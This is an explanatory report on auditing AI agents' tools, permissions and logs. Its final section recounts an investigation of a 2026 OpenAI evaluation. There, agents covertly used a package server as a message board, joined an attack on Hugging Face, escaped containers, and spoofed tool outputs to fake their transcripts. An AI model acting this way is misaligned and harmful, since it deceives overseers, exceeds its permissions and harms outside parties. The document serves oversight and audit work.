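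Neither method shows whether a tool's definition matches what the tool does. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19,200 tool descriptions from 2,214 MCP servers with the code behind them and found that 9.93% did not match. A description counted as a mismatch if the tool's function differed from it, or if running the tool had an effect it left out. In the paper's illustration, a tool described as a weather query also saves the city, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service.

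The share of tools with hidden functions or effects is lower than 9.93%, because a large part of that figure is failures of occurrence, where the description promised more than the code could do. The comparison relied on a language model's judgement. Shi and colleagues tried to reduce its errors by asking the model once whether the description and code agreed and once whether they conflicted, then having it resolve any disagreement between its two answers.

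### Fingerprints of tool definitions

An auditor can detect changes to a tool's definition by fingerprinting the definition when the developer approves the tool and again at the start of each session. The fingerprints will differ if the name, description or schema has changed.

Both fingerprint calculations must treat spaces and field order the same way. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reports that a check of 781 fingerprints of server descriptions raised 34 false alarms because one program had removed spaces before computing the fingerprint and the other had not.

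The fingerprint covers only the tool's definition, so it won't reveal a change in the tool's code. Pinning the tool's version number doesn't rule out such a change either. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same test inputs to 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks. The responses of seven tools changed although the servers' version numbers stayed the same.

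None of the seven changes is evidence of an attack. Three of the tools belonged to a weather service, whose answers are expected to change. Another three gave different error messages after the researchers reinstalled the servers, apparently because nobody had pinned the version of a supporting library. The last was a documentation tool whose recommendations grew less like the original ones for weeks, and the researchers did not identify the cause.

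Chen and colleagues propose recording a trusted tool's answers to a set of test inputs, later sending a secret selection of those inputs, and comparing the answers. If a changed tool answers differently on a fraction φ of inputs, the chance that m random tests detect it is 1 − (1 − φ)^m. For a tool that differs on 15% of inputs, eight tests have a 1 − 0.85⁸, or about 73%, chance of detecting the change. A trial with a tool that adds numbers produced the same rate.

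If the tests never reach the changed behaviour, φ is zero and running more of them doesn't help. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the code of several tools without changing their definitions. One tool performed a calculation on a stored table of numbers. The tests named tables that nobody had created, so the original and the replacement returned the same message, that the table didn't exist, and the replacement passed every time. Overall, the check reduced the tasks in which the agent received a wrong value from 15 of 16 to 9 of 16.

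A tool that returns the usual answer while copying the data elsewhere would also pass. An auditor needs the code or a record of the traffic to catch such a tool.

### Tool lists that change during a session

An MCP server can change its tool list while an agent is working. Suppose a server adds a tool for exporting contacts at 10:20, the agent calls it at 10:25 and the server removes it at 10:30. An auditor who compared lists at 10:00 and 11:00 would find no difference. The auditor can catch such changes by keeping a timestamped copy of the tool list from every request to the model and matching each tool call to the list that applied when the model made it.

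Even this can miss tools if the agent searches an online registry as it works. The tool definitions may then appear in the search results, so the auditor should look there too.

In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured longer-term changes by comparing published versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and withdrawn 22.1%. New tools were also among the most common changes, and a manifest based on the first version would omit them.

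*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) studied the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. These servers make up 21% of all 21,643 in the registry. The address of 4.2% of the 8,900 had moved to a different host under the same server name, and Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine.

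Bharti followed all the entries in the same registry for fixed periods and found that only 11.9% changed within 30 days. Rechecking just the 5% of servers that had changed most often would have caught only about 20% of the previously known servers whose descriptions later changed, so it is safer to fingerprint every server's list.

The MCP Registry doesn't hold tool definitions, so the auditor has to get the tool lists from the servers and should save them promptly. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites an audit in which 41.6% of confirmed internet-facing servers disappeared within three days.

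### What the agent's credentials allow

An agent's effective permissions are everything its credentials allow once all the rules have been combined. An auditor can work them out in rounds:

1. Start with the accounts and keys that the developer gave the agent.
2. Add what each one can do directly, through its groups and through any roles it can take on. Subtract whatever another rule forbids.
3. Search the data that these permissions let the agent read for further credentials.
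4. Add the permissions of those credentials, and repeat until a round adds nothing.

In the first round for the reporting agent, the auditor finds that the agent's account can read a shared folder. A script in that folder contains the password to the payroll database, so the agent can reach the database too. The database holds a key to the firm's backup store, which gives the agent access to the backups. The backups contain no working credentials, so the search ends there. The manifest lists neither the database nor the backup store.

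This calculation assumes that the software enforces its rules correctly. It also leaves out credentials the agent might find elsewhere, such as a key someone posted publicly by mistake. The full permissions of a key to an outside service may be recorded only by that service.

Automated scans can help an auditor decide where to look, but many of their warnings are wrong. Kraishan's scanner flagged over-broad permissions in 0.88% of 14,353 MCP servers. Only 10 of the 42 warnings checked by hand were correct, which lowers the estimated share to 0.21%.

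The scanner was more reliable at finding servers that forward the user's own credential to another service. Of its 42 warnings, 33 were correct, and the corrected prevalence estimate was 0.54%. The practice is rare, but it makes the other service's log less useful as an independent record. That service logs the action under the user's name, so the auditor can't tell from the log whether the user or the agent was responsible.

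### Outgoing traffic and shared storage

The auditor can list every destination that the agent's machine contacts and try to match each to a declared tool. An unmatched destination may be an undeclared tool or a routine update service.

This check misses undeclared uses of approved destinations. If an approved server forwards requests to another server, a gateway near the agent records only the first connection. Traffic between two machines on the same internal network may not cross a gateway.

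Shared storage needs its own review. For each store, the auditor lists which agents can write to it and which can read from it. If one agent can write a file that another can read, the first can send messages to the second, whatever the store is for. If twenty agents can all read and write the same cache, they have 20 × 19 = 380 one-way channels between them, even if no manifest lists a messaging tool.

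The auditor can then look for files that don't fit the store's purpose, and should check file and folder names as well as contents. An agent may have deleted a message before the inspection or put it inside a file that looks normal. If the agents share an account, the store's records may not show which of them wrote a file.

### The package server at OpenAI

The package server in OpenAI's July 2026 incident was an internal copy of JFrog Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, it was meant to let agents install software packages without contacting public package registries directly. In a shorter account, OpenAI says it had not enabled communication between agents in many of the training environments involved.

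The agents shared credentials for downloading packages and used them to set up a message board on the server, without exploiting a vulnerability.

| Date in 2026 | Event, according to OpenAI's technical report |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes the first known file to the server |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message, asking for a missing file |
| Around 26 May | An internal team notices an agent using the message board |
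| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads responders to the board, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI takes the server offline and rebuilds it |
| 8 July | Agents are exchanging messages on the rebuilt server |
| 20 July | Responders disable 311 storage areas used for messages |

Staff first noticed the board about two weeks after the first message, and responders took another eight weeks to disable those storage areas. In early July, the leaders of incident detection and response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Investigators later counted more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents, according to Redwood Research.

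The facts in OpenAI's report suggest what an auditor would have found in May with each check, assuming the manifest listed the tools OpenAI had provided.

| Check | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Manifest against the definitions sent to the model | No difference, because the agents could use the tools they already had |
| Fingerprints of the definitions | No change |
| Outgoing traffic | Connections to an approved internal server |
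| Effective permissions | A shared credential that allowed agents to write to the server |
| Shared storage | Files that were not software packages |

Only the permissions check could have revealed the channel before any agent used it. The auditor would also have had to recognise that agents can communicate through a package server that many of them can write to.

### Why unused access does not appear in the log

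An auditor can prove that a manifest is incomplete by finding one genuine call in the log to a tool that the manifest doesn't list. Finding no such call is much weaker evidence that the manifest is complete, because the log may omit some calls and any programs that a shell command started.

Even a perfect log records only what the agent did. Suppose an agent has permission to delete a firm's backups but has had no reason to do so in 5,000 tasks. Its log contains no deletions, but it still has the permission. An unusual task, or a more persistent model on the same account, could lead to a deletion without anyone changing a setting.

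Agents' use of OpenAI's message board depended heavily on the task. Of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part when it let them work longer. An auditor who read only the logs of short, solvable tasks might have seen almost no sign of the channel, even if the agents on those tasks could reach the same server.

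A direct test is better evidence of access. With the developer's permission, the auditor can use the agent's credentials in its normal environment to write a harmless marked file to the package server, then try to read it from a second agent's environment. If the file can be read there, the channel exists, even if no agent has used it. If the server refuses, that account could not use that route at that moment, but another route may still be open.

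## How many items must be sampled, and what does a clean sample show?

An auditor can test one package server with a marked file, but can't check every event in a large log or every component in a large system this way. Auditors usually check a sample instead. A sample can reveal items missing from the developer's records only if it comes from a list that could contain them, so the auditor has to choose the list before working out the sample size.

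### Choosing the list

A common mistake is to use the log under test as the sampling frame, the list from which auditors draw the sample, because the sample then cannot include any event the log omits. According to the UK auditing standard published by the FRC, a sample is meant to support conclusions about the population it came from, so a sample of log entries supports conclusions only about log entries.

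The PCAOB distinguishes sampling risk, the risk that a sample differs from the whole, from nonsampling risk, which covers every other way an auditor can reach a wrong conclusion. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022) makes the same distinction. The PCAOB's example of nonsampling risk is an auditor who confirms the customer debts recorded in a company's books and expects this to reveal unrecorded ones. An auditor who checks every entry in a log has no sampling risk, but still hasn't tested whether any are missing.

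Accountants check later payments to find unrecorded debts, and someone auditing an AI developer can similarly look for later effects of an agent's actions. A file that someone else's server received in March, or a charge on the model provider's next invoice, should match an entry in the March log.

The PCAOB also requires every item in the population to have a chance of selection. For example, if a mail gateway's list starts on 8 March, a sample from it can't reveal emails missing from the first week of the log.

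If the auditor can get both lists in machine-readable form, matching every item is better than sampling. Sampling is more useful when a person has to examine each item, or when the developer lets the auditor read the log only on its premises. The auditor can then bring a few hundred events from the independent list and look up each one in the log.

### How many items to draw

Suppose the auditor hopes to find no missing events and wants to know how large a sample would make that result convincing.

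1. If a fraction p of the events on the independent list is missing from the log, a randomly drawn event is in the log with probability 1 − p.
2. The probability that n random draws are all in the log is (1 − p)ⁿ.
3. The auditor wants a log with this many gaps to pass no more than 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ must be at most 0.05.
4. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p). The inequality reverses because ln(1 − p) is negative.

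For a loss rate p of 1%, the auditor needs 299 events (2.996 ÷ 0.01005 = 298.1, rounded up). A quick approximation is 3 ÷ p.

| Loss rate to rule out | Events needed for 95% confidence | Events needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The PCAOB similarly says that an auditor who can tolerate a 5% failure rate and finds no failures in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low. With two or more failures, the risk may be too high. This is because, if a log were missing exactly 5% of events, a sample of 60 events would include two or fewer of the missing ones about 42% of the time.

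The PCAOB notes that population size has virtually no effect on sample size unless the population is very small. A sample of 299 is as informative about a log of 100 million events as about one of 100,000, so a rule such as "check 1% of the log" makes little sense.

The 95% figure means that a log missing 1% or more of its events would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that the log is complete.

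### When an item is missing or can't be checked

The table applies only if every event in the sample is found in the log. An auditor who wants to allow one missing event and still rule out a loss rate of 1% needs a sample of 473, and should decide this before drawing the sample. A developer might ask the auditor to disregard a failed sample and draw another, but a log missing 1% of its events has about a 22% chance of passing at least one of five such samples.

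If 3 events are missing from a sample of 2,995, the best estimate for a list of a million is about 1,000 missing events, with a 95% upper limit of about 2,600. The developer may argue that the three are atypical, perhaps because a disk failed. Under the IAASA standard, an anomaly has to be "demonstrably not representative" of the population, so the developer should produce evidence of the disk failure and of which entries it affected.

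The auditor also needs to decide in advance whether an entry with missing fields counts as present. Nian and colleagues measure coverage and fidelity separately, and the auditor could likewise report two results for the same sample, such as 299 of 299 events present and 287 of 299 with all required fields.

Sometimes an auditor can't check a sampled item, for example because the relevant part of the log is unreadable. The PCAOB says that auditors testing a company's controls should ordinarily count such items as failures and consider why they couldn't examine them. Leaving these items out would let a developer improve its results by losing the parts of its log that would reveal problems.

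An auditor with other good evidence may be able to accept less than 95% confidence from the sample. The PCAOB describes a simple model in which the overall risk of missing a serious error is the product of several risks:

overall risk = risk that an error arises × risk that the company's controls miss it × risk that other audit tests miss it × risk that the sample misses it

Suppose the auditor wants an overall risk of 5% and assumes that an error is certain to arise, with a 50% chance that the developer's controls miss it and a 30% chance that the auditor's other tests miss it. The auditor can then accept a 33% chance that the sample misses it too, and ruling out a 1% loss rate would take 110 events instead of 299. The PCAOB cautions that this audit risk model doesn't include every factor. The model also treats the risks as independent, which they may not be in an AI audit. If the sample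 and another test both rely on the same mail gateway, a fault in the gateway could undermine both.

### One missing event in a million

A loss rate is a poor guide to whether one important event is missing. Suppose the independent list has a million events and the log omits one of them, an email that sent a contract to a journalist. A random sample of 2,995 events has a 0.3% chance of including that email. The auditor would need to draw 950,000 events to have a 95% chance of including it.

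A clean sample of 2,995 is good evidence that fewer than 1,000 of the million events are missing. That may be enough for calculating an agent's average error rate, but it wouldn't show whether the agent ever leaked a contract.

The research agent in the earlier example had seven unexplained uploads among 10,000 requests. A sample of 299 requests would have had about a 19% chance of including at least one.

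### When someone chooses what to omit

The sample-size formula still works if a developer removed entries on purpose, because it assumes that the auditor samples at random, not that entries go missing at random. But a low loss rate is much less reassuring in that case.

Suppose ten of the million events are harmful. If a fault deletes 0.1% of entries at random, there is about a 99% chance that all ten are still in the log. A developer who wants to hide them can delete only those ten, a loss rate of 0.001%. An auditor would need to sample about 259,000 events to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten.

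For the same reason, an auditor who finds no tampering in part of a log can't assume the rest is intact. A developer whose weekday logs are missing only a few entries because of ordinary faults may still have deleted every entry from one Saturday night.

The auditor should take a fingerprint of the log before drawing the sample, because a developer that learns which events are in the sample before handing over the log can add the missing entries. Selecting items with random numbers is safer than picking them by eye. The PCAOB accepts "haphazard" selection as one way to get a representative sample, but a developer that knows an auditor's habits could guess which items the auditor is likely to pick. Taking every hundredth item is also predictable unless the starting point is random.

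One deliberate omission should change the audit, regardless of the omission rate it implies. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider the cause of each failure, and says that an irregularity ordinarily requires them to consider the implications more broadly than an error does. If an engineer removed one entry to hide a leak, the auditor should ask what else that engineer could edit, and only then estimate how many entries are missing.

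### Checking more of the risky events

Auditors are more likely to find serious errors if they divide the list into groups, or strata, and check more of the items that could do the most harm. The PCAOB says auditors should examine individually any item for which they can't justify accepting some sampling risk, then sample from the others. Inspectors on the nuclear walkdowns treated equipment that could drain a fuel pool similarly.

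In this invented example, an auditor divides a million events from a network gateway into three groups.

| Group | Events | Events checked | Chance of including one particular omitted event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 800 | 800 | 100% |
| Uploads to outside addresses | 19,200 | 2,995 | 15.6% |
| Everything else | 980,000 | 299 | 0.03% |

The auditor checks 4,094 events. A simple random sample of the same size would have about a 0.4% chance of including any particular event, whether it was a payment or a routine look-up. With stratification, the auditor checks every payment and is 38 times more likely to check a given upload, but is less likely to check a given routine event.

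The auditor should also report the results for each group separately, because a single loss rate for the whole log would hide the differences between groups. If the samples are clean, fewer than 20 uploads are probably missing, but thousands of events could be missing from the last group.

The auditor should group requests using information in the independent record, such as their destination or size. If the auditor uses risk labels from the harness, a developer can put a harmful upload in the routine group by mislabelling it. The gateway's fields can also mislead, because an agent could send a stolen file in small pieces to a server it normally uses, and each piece would look like a routine request.

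### Planting test events

If nobody outside the developer's control has a list to sample from, the auditor can make one by repeating the walkdown's test of logging points many times. The auditor then knows exactly what should be in the log, including events such as file deletions that a network gateway wouldn't record.

Suppose an auditor gets an agent to delete 50 harmless files and all 50 deletions appear in the log. At 95% confidence, the log could still be missing up to 5.8% of such deletions, which is the p that solves (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05. Lowering this limit to 1% would take 299 deletions, all of them logged.

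This limit applies only to the kind of event the auditor planted. Fifty logged file deletions are no evidence that the harness logs emails. If the auditor plants ten events of each of five kinds and all fifty appear in the log, the limit for each kind is about 26%, which is fairly weak.

Planted events also tend to be too ordinary. The coding harness SWE-agent dropped replies that contained several tool calls or an invalid argument. An auditor who planted 50 well-formed single calls would probably have found all 50 in its log and missed the fault. Calls that fail, time out or arrive together are worth planting because programmers are more likely to have forgotten those cases.

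Software engineers have a similar problem when they estimate how many defects a program contains. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces one method to Mills, who in 1972 proposed adding artificial defects to a program before testing it. If testers find half of the artificial defects, they have probably found about half of the real ones, provided that both kinds are equally hard to find. Later researchers objected that artificial defects are much easier to find. Applying the method to a log assumes that the harness is as likely to record a planted event as a real one.

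An auditor can also plant errors to test the checking method. Dai and colleagues removed replies from 14 of aider's logs, and their comparison with an outside record detected all 14 omissions. With only 14 trials, however, the method could still miss up to 19% of omissions of that kind.

### Can the developer recognise a test?

If the developer can recognise planted events, it can make sure they reach the log. All 50 would then appear, no matter how many real events were missing.

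Tests can be easy to spot if they come from an account created last week, arrive exactly every ten minutes, or contain a phrase no customer would write. An auditor can make them harder to spot by copying past tasks with small changes, spreading them over several weeks, and sending them through established accounts with the account holders' consent. The developer's management may have to approve the testing, but they can approve a three-month period without learning the dates or the accounts. The auditor should reveal which events were tests only after taking a fingerprint of the log.

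The auditor could check whether planted events look real by mixing them with real events and asking someone familiar with the system to pick out the planted ones. If that person does much better than chance, the developer probably could too.

Planted tests are better at finding careless omissions than deliberate ones, because the events a developer has most reason to omit are also the hardest to imitate convincingly. For example, an auditor can't leak a real contract to a real journalist. Sending a fake contract to an address the auditor controls is much safer, but someone who opens the file may realise it is fake.

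### Estimating components that no scan found

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, can estimate how many real components an inventory has missed, which planted components can't show. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch another group. If most of the second group have marks, the first catch probably included most of the population.

Suppose one scan of an AI system finds 400 components and another finds 300, with 240 in common.

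| | Second scan found it | Second scan missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First scan found it | 240 | 160 |
| First scan missed it | 60 | Unknown |

The second scan found 240 of the first scan's 400 components, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the components in the system, its 300 components imply a total of 300 ÷ 0.6 = 500. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

estimated total = (found by the first scan × found by the second scan) ÷ found by both

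The two scans found 400 + 300 − 240 = 460 different components, and an estimated 40 more appear on neither list. The combined list would therefore cover about 92% of the system.

Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, recommend giving a range as well as a single number. In this example, the usual 95% range is about 482 to 518 components, so between about 22 and 58 are missing from both lists. The range covers only random variation and depends on the method's other assumptions being true.

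The estimate assumes that the system stays the same between scans and that the auditor can tell when both scans have found the same component. If 40 of the shared components appeared under different names, the apparent overlap would fall to 200 and the estimate would rise to 600. In the inspections that Briand and colleagues studied, two people merged the lists of defects by hand to avoid this kind of error.

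### Scans with the same blind spots

The estimate also assumes that the second scan is as likely to find a component the first scan missed as one it found. This is often false for inventory tools because they follow fixed rules. If both tools skip the same folders, and those folders contain another 200 components, the counts in the table don't change. The estimate is still 500, but the system has 700 components and the combined list covers only 66% of them.

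*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) argues that if two agents built on the same underlying system confirm each other's findings, this amounts to "one opinion, not two". Two scanners that read the same lockfile have the same weakness. They will agree on nearly everything in the file, so the estimate will suggest that almost nothing is missing.

An auditor can reduce the problem by using different methods, such as a file scan and a record of what the system loads while it runs. But methods that are too different can make the estimate too high. If the file scan finds 400 components, the run-time record finds 300 and only 100 appear in both, the estimate is 1,200. The real total could be much lower, because each method is good at finding components that the other can't detect.

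Someone who hides a component will try to hide it from every scan, so it will probably be missing from both the lists and the estimate.

Better statistics can correct for some dependence between lists. *Two-way capture-recapture methods with emphasis on the bootstrap*, by Sangnawakij, Lerdsuwansri and Pijitrattana, identifies a method for calculating ranges that remain fairly reliable when two sources are moderately dependent, and applies it to data on heroin use in Thailand. But no calculation can recover a type of component that neither scan can find.

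### How well the method has worked on software defects

Researchers have tested capture-recapture on software inspections, in which several people separately read a document and list its defects. Each reader corresponds to one scan. The researchers often knew how many defects there were, so they could check the estimates.

Briand and colleagues used eight requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. Six to eight software professionals at NASA had read each document. The researchers formed every possible team of a given size from these readers and compared six ways of estimating the total number of defects.

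The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four readers, none of the six methods met the researchers' standard, a typical error of no more than 20% and no wildly wrong estimates. With three readers, the typical estimate from one of the better methods, the jackknife, was 27% too low. Some other methods had smaller typical errors but occasionally gave estimates several times the true number. Adding a fixed correction didn't reliably solve the problem.

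The researchers recommended the jackknife for teams of four or more because it allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Its simplest form takes the number of different items found and adds a fraction of the items that only one reader found. Suppose four scans find 480 different components, and 60 of these appear in only one scan. With four scans the fraction is 3/4, so the estimate is 480 + 60 × 3/4 = 525 components.

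An auditor with only two scans is in a weaker position. In *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated two readers inspecting a document with 30 defects. In one set of simulations, each reader had a 72% chance of finding an easy defect and an 8% chance of finding a hard one. They ran 1,000 inspections for each mixture of easy and hard defects.

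| Share of defects that were hard to find | Typical error of the Lincoln-Petersen estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 3% too low |
| One third | 30% too low |
| Two thirds | 57% too low |
| All | 77% too low |

With two thirds of the defects hard to find, the typical estimate was 13 defects instead of 30. The two readers mostly found the same easy defects, and this large overlap made it look as if few were left. When all the defects were hard to find, the readers found none in common in 808 of the 1,000 inspections, so the formula divided by zero and gave no estimate. A version by the statistician Chapman always gives an estimate, but its typical estimate was 73% too low.

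In tests with real readers, described in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that capture-recapture underestimates the number of remaining faults because software inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. They reduced the error by separating faults that many readers found from faults that few found, but deciding where to divide them requires experience from earlier inspections.

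An inaccurate estimate can still help someone decide whether to look again. El-Emam and Laitenberger give the example of a firm that wants to find at least 57% of the defects in a document. The document has 30 defects, and readers have found 20. If the firm's estimate of the total is 20% too low, it will believe it has found 83% of the defects instead of 67%, but it will still correctly decide that it has met its target. In their simulations, deciding with Chapman's version worked better than the common practice of never inspecting a document again.

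An auditor can use the estimate for component inventories in the same way. An estimate of 40 missing components is a good reason to run a third scan with a different method. If the estimate is zero, the auditor should check whether the scans could have missed the same components before relying on it.

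## What have outsiders found when they examined AI developers' records?

During a security evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026, AI agents used the company's package server as a message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face's systems. In August, three outside researchers drew a random sample of 100 messages to test how much of the incident appeared in the records OpenAI had given them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the inquiry with Redwood Research and describes it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

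### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which METR values at about $400,000. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't query OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for each dataset. They also couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had cut off access to the model after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

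OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, although virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The researchers agreed to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the evaluation itself contribute to their behaviour?

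The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The last exclusion matters most for completeness, because even a perfect account of one week can't show whether something similar happened at another time.

OpenAI supplied two main records. One was a copy of the part of the package server that served as the main message board. It contained about 20 million files and folders, 1.2 million of which had names beginning with "zz", the prefix agents used for messages. Most of these were fragments of files, and METR identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages among them. The researchers worked only with the "zz" entries, but an OpenAI employee helped them examine the other 18.8 million, which didn't look like deliberate communication.

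The other record was a set of transcripts. Each is the log of one agent's run and includes the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

### Tracing messages back to their authors

With two records, the researchers could test whether the transcripts were complete by working in the right direction, from messages on the board to the agents that wrote them.

| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI selected them | Sampled messages traced to an agent |
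|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | By searching for signs of the intrusion | No test yet |
| 5–6 August | The same, about 285 in all | As before | 3 of the 15 about the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | By adding every transcript from the evaluation that week that named the board and its "zz" prefix | 99 of 100 |

For the first set, OpenAI had searched for terms such as Hugging Face's web address and the vulnerabilities the agents used. A search like this tends to find activity investigators already know about. On the second visit, the researchers sampled 100 messages. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the researchers identified the writers of only three. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and identified six. It also repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about attacking Hugging Face, and traced 25% of them to their writers. The transcripts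 probably covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

Before that visit, METR had sent OpenAI a proposal for broader datasets but offered to continue with the existing ones if its report described their limits. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying the full data would take substantial extra time to assemble. After the test showed how much was missing, OpenAI invited the researchers back and gave them the larger set. The search that produced this set was simple enough for an outsider to judge.

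In the final test, the researchers traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely author. They concluded that the agents in the set produced well over 95% of the board's activity and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. With one author and seven exact actions unidentified, the sample alone supports slightly weaker claims. At 95% confidence, the agents produced at least 95.3% of the activity, and the transcripts captured at least about 87%.

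Some of the gaps arose when an agent's container (the isolated environment in which it runs) was reset. The agent lost its recent memory and the transcript lost the same stretch, but any messages the agent had posted stayed on the board. One agent later reasoned about seeing messages that it had written but didn't remember sending. METR used a separate method to estimate that resets had removed 3–4% of the agents' activity after the agents found the board. OpenAI had part of that method redacted, so readers can't check the estimate.

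Three other messages appeared between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after their authors' transcripts ended. Those transcripts may have stopped too early, but a background program wrote the last of the three messages and could have kept running after the agent finished.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The researchers estimated them from points where an agent had seen the time, for instance by running a command that prints the date. To test this method, they hid known times and estimated each one from the known times around it. The median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. OpenAI supplied the true times of 20 actions as a further check.

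### What the message test could miss

A sample from the board can reveal a missing transcript only if the agent in that transcript used the board. Agents also exchanged files through an outside service and through Hugging Face itself. METR scanned the transcripts and judged that only a small minority of communication took place off the board. But OpenAI had chosen most of those transcripts because they mentioned the main board, so both the sample and the scan could miss an agent that used only another channel.

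The board itself may also have lost messages. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator control of the machines that ran it. The researchers saw agents try and fail to delete messages earlier in the month, but had no transcripts from 19 July.

The board is useful for checking the agents, although they may have been able to alter it by the time it was copied. It is much weaker evidence for checking OpenAI, because OpenAI supplied both the board and the transcripts. The company attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the researchers noticed no sign that it had, but they couldn't confirm this by comparing one OpenAI record with another.

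### Genuine transcripts with false results

The researchers also found that some transcripts contained false entries. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which required them to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret code. Many of the tasks were impossible. Agents worked out how to generate the codes without breaking in. They believed an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code obtained this way, which gave them a reason to fake their logs. OpenAI had not actually switched on such a check.

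An agent could do this in three steps:

1. It broke out of its container into the surrounding virtual machine, where a program carried out its tool calls.
2. It replaced or interfered with that program.
3. It issued an ordinary-looking command, and the altered program ran something else or returned an invented result.

In one transcript, an agent appears to print "REAL" and then pause, but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST", with no pause. METR found clear evidence of such spoofing in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. All the cases it found were small tests that were easy to spot, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. Preparations for a spoof did appear in the transcript, so a reader could in principle find where the tool results became unreliable.

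OpenAI says of the same behaviour, in its own technical report, that no manipulation attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts. OpenAI may have meant only that no attempt changed saved logs. In that case, the harness would have accurately recorded a result that was already false when it arrived, so the log would have kept its integrity but failed on occurrence. Alternatively, the graders and monitors may have read a different log from the one the researchers received. Neither report settles which explanation, if either, is correct.

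To expose these false results, an auditor would need a record of what actually ran, written outside the virtual machine the agent had taken over.

### Using a model to read the transcripts

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They ran twelve searches across the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deleting messages or deceiving people. For each section of each transcript, the model listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies then summarised the highest-rated examples and a random selection of the rest.

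The model made errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice. It overlooked a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and in another analysis it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to describe events from the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

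GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR saw no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have detected one.

This makes the negative findings less reliable than the positive ones. A person can check a spoofed command that the model flags, but a search that finds nothing is reliable only if the model missed nothing relevant. The first search for deception missed the spoofing, and the researchers learned of it only on their third visit. A later search designed to find spoofing missed at least one case they already knew about, by the agent that had started the message board. The same caution applies to the finding that only three to six agents considered alerting a human and that none of them did so.

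An auditor could measure this weakness by adding known spoofs to copies of some transcripts and counting how many the model finds. Using a second model from another company would also help, since it would be less likely to share the first one's biases.

GPT-5.6 Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers didn't have time to read much of the output from several searches, including one for attempts to evade security checks. They were less confident in their conclusions than they would have been for a simpler incident. But METR thought the investigation wouldn't have been feasible in the time available without AI help.

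### Evidence that OpenAI had but had not recognised

The table of key events in OpenAI's own report covers 92 days, from 20 April to 20 July, whereas almost all of the outside researchers' data came from seven days.

| | METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main period | 7–13 July | 20 April–20 July |
| Records | Transcripts, a copy of the message board, interviews | Its own logs and transcripts, saved server data, information from Hugging Face |
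| Who selected them | OpenAI, using a search close to one METR had proposed for the last set | OpenAI |
| Outside check | The researchers were outsiders | The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings |
| Estimate of missing records | Just under 10% of activity on the main board | None given |

Neither report confirms the other. The outside researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

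OpenAI could later date the agents' first file on the package server to the minute, so at least some of the early evidence had survived. But for much of the incident, nobody had read it or understood what it meant.

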